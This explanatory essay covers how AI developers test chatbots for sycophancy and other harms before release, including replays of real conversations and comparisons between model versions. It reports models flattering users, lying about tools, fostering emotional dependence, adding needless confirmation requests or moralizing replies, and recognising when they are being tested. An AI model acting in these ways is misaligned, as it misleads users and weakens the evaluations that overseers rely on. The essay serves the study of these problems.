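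Anthropic also tests for sycophancy. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a third-party fact-check, confirms that the company reported 70 to 85 percent less sycophancy in Claude 4.5 models than in Claude Opus 4.1. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. But "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, became slightly more common. A company that tested only for sycophancy could easily mistake that change for greater honesty.

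Sycophancy tests can also give conflicting results. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with the user's stated opinion, and validated the user too readily when giving personal advice. The table shows the change in percentage points from the fine-tuned version to the final model.

| Sycophancy test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
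| Abandons a correct answer | −10.8 | +7.4 | −5.2 |
| Agrees with a stated opinion | −0.1 | +13.9 | +8.7 |
| Validates too readily | −2.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

Tülu 3 became less sycophantic on the first test but more sycophantic on the second. For OLMo 3, most of the rise in agreement with opinions came from the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. A company that tested the model right after preference training would have missed most of the rise.

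OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra for the harm that flattery can do over a long conversation. It simulated difficult users in extended chats about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and counted the share of replies that followed its policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. In another test, OpenAI removed the search tool from a model whose task required it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra. The missing search tool resembles the failed booking tool in the simulations, where admitting the problem lowered a model's rating.

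A test can protect users only if a bad result stops the release. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. Passing is weaker evidence if the model can detect tests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal activations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

### Replaying real chats

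Companies can make tests more realistic by using the kinds of chats they train on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how to do this. Two members of the team, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also led the study of gameable users.

The team cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of bad behavior. The chats come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so they resemble the chats the company can train on.

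Across about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models, the method worked well for large changes in prohibited content. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed chats predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses. But across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies.

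| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The method gave useful warning about lies and needless questions, both of which approval training had produced elsewhere. It predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, but reliance more than doubled. One possible reason is that the older model had written all the earlier replies in each chat, so the new model had no chance to build a relationship with the user. However, the researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

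None of the 20 categories covers ordinary sycophancy, such as praising a bad business plan. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method could measure any behavior, so the company could add a category for sycophancy. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 2 percent of users receive harmful encouragement in 1 percent of their replies, the overall rate is only 20 per 100,000 replies. To notice the pattern, the company would have to include any stored notes about the user in the replay and break down the results by type of user.

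Realism is the method's clearest advantage. When asked to spot tests, GPT-5.2 labeled about 5 percent of both real and replayed chats as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests. But this advantage may shrink with newer models. In replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6 percent of the time, up from 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

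Outside researchers can use WildChat instead of private logs to forecast model behavior. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64 percent of cases.

### Comparing defaults before and after an update

A company can detect changes in default behavior by replaying the same ordinary prompts with the old and new models. It can count refusals, compliments, goodbyes and closing questions in both sets of replies, and look for words that have suddenly become common. Comparing live traffic from before and after a release is less reliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the rate of bad behavior typically varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI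 changed the system prompt.

OpenAI already publishes comparisons of this kind for safety. It compares GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant on the same difficult prompts in the system card for its August updates to GPT-5.6. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in older cards, because its policies, prompts and grading have changed. The May update was also meant to reduce sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, which quotes a short announcement that contains no figures.

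Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss gradual changes. If each update makes flattery 10 percent more common, no single comparison looks alarming, but seven updates nearly double it. In April 2025, such a comparison would also have understated the problem because the previous model was already sycophantic. Comparing every update with the same older model solves this, but engineers then have to decide which differences are improvements.

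### What companies say they optimize for

These safeguards have to compete with a company's other goals. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy increases engagement, while users bear most of the risks.

Han and colleagues at Meta say they want to extend their method to retention, engagement and trust, which they describe as measures of long-term satisfaction. That description doesn't fit users who return out of dependence rather than because they find the chatbot useful.

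OpenAI puts more emphasis on its own judgment. After the GPT-4o rollback, it wrote that user feedback was critical but that the company was responsible for interpreting it correctly. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI's models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions, which probably reduces usage somewhat.

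Yet in internal memos in late 2025, OpenAI called for more daily users and better use of user signals. The company can pursue these goals and still uphold a policy against dependence if it gives up some growth when the two conflict. Outsiders could check whether it does if OpenAI published the measures it uses to decide A/B tests and the test results for candidate models it rejected.
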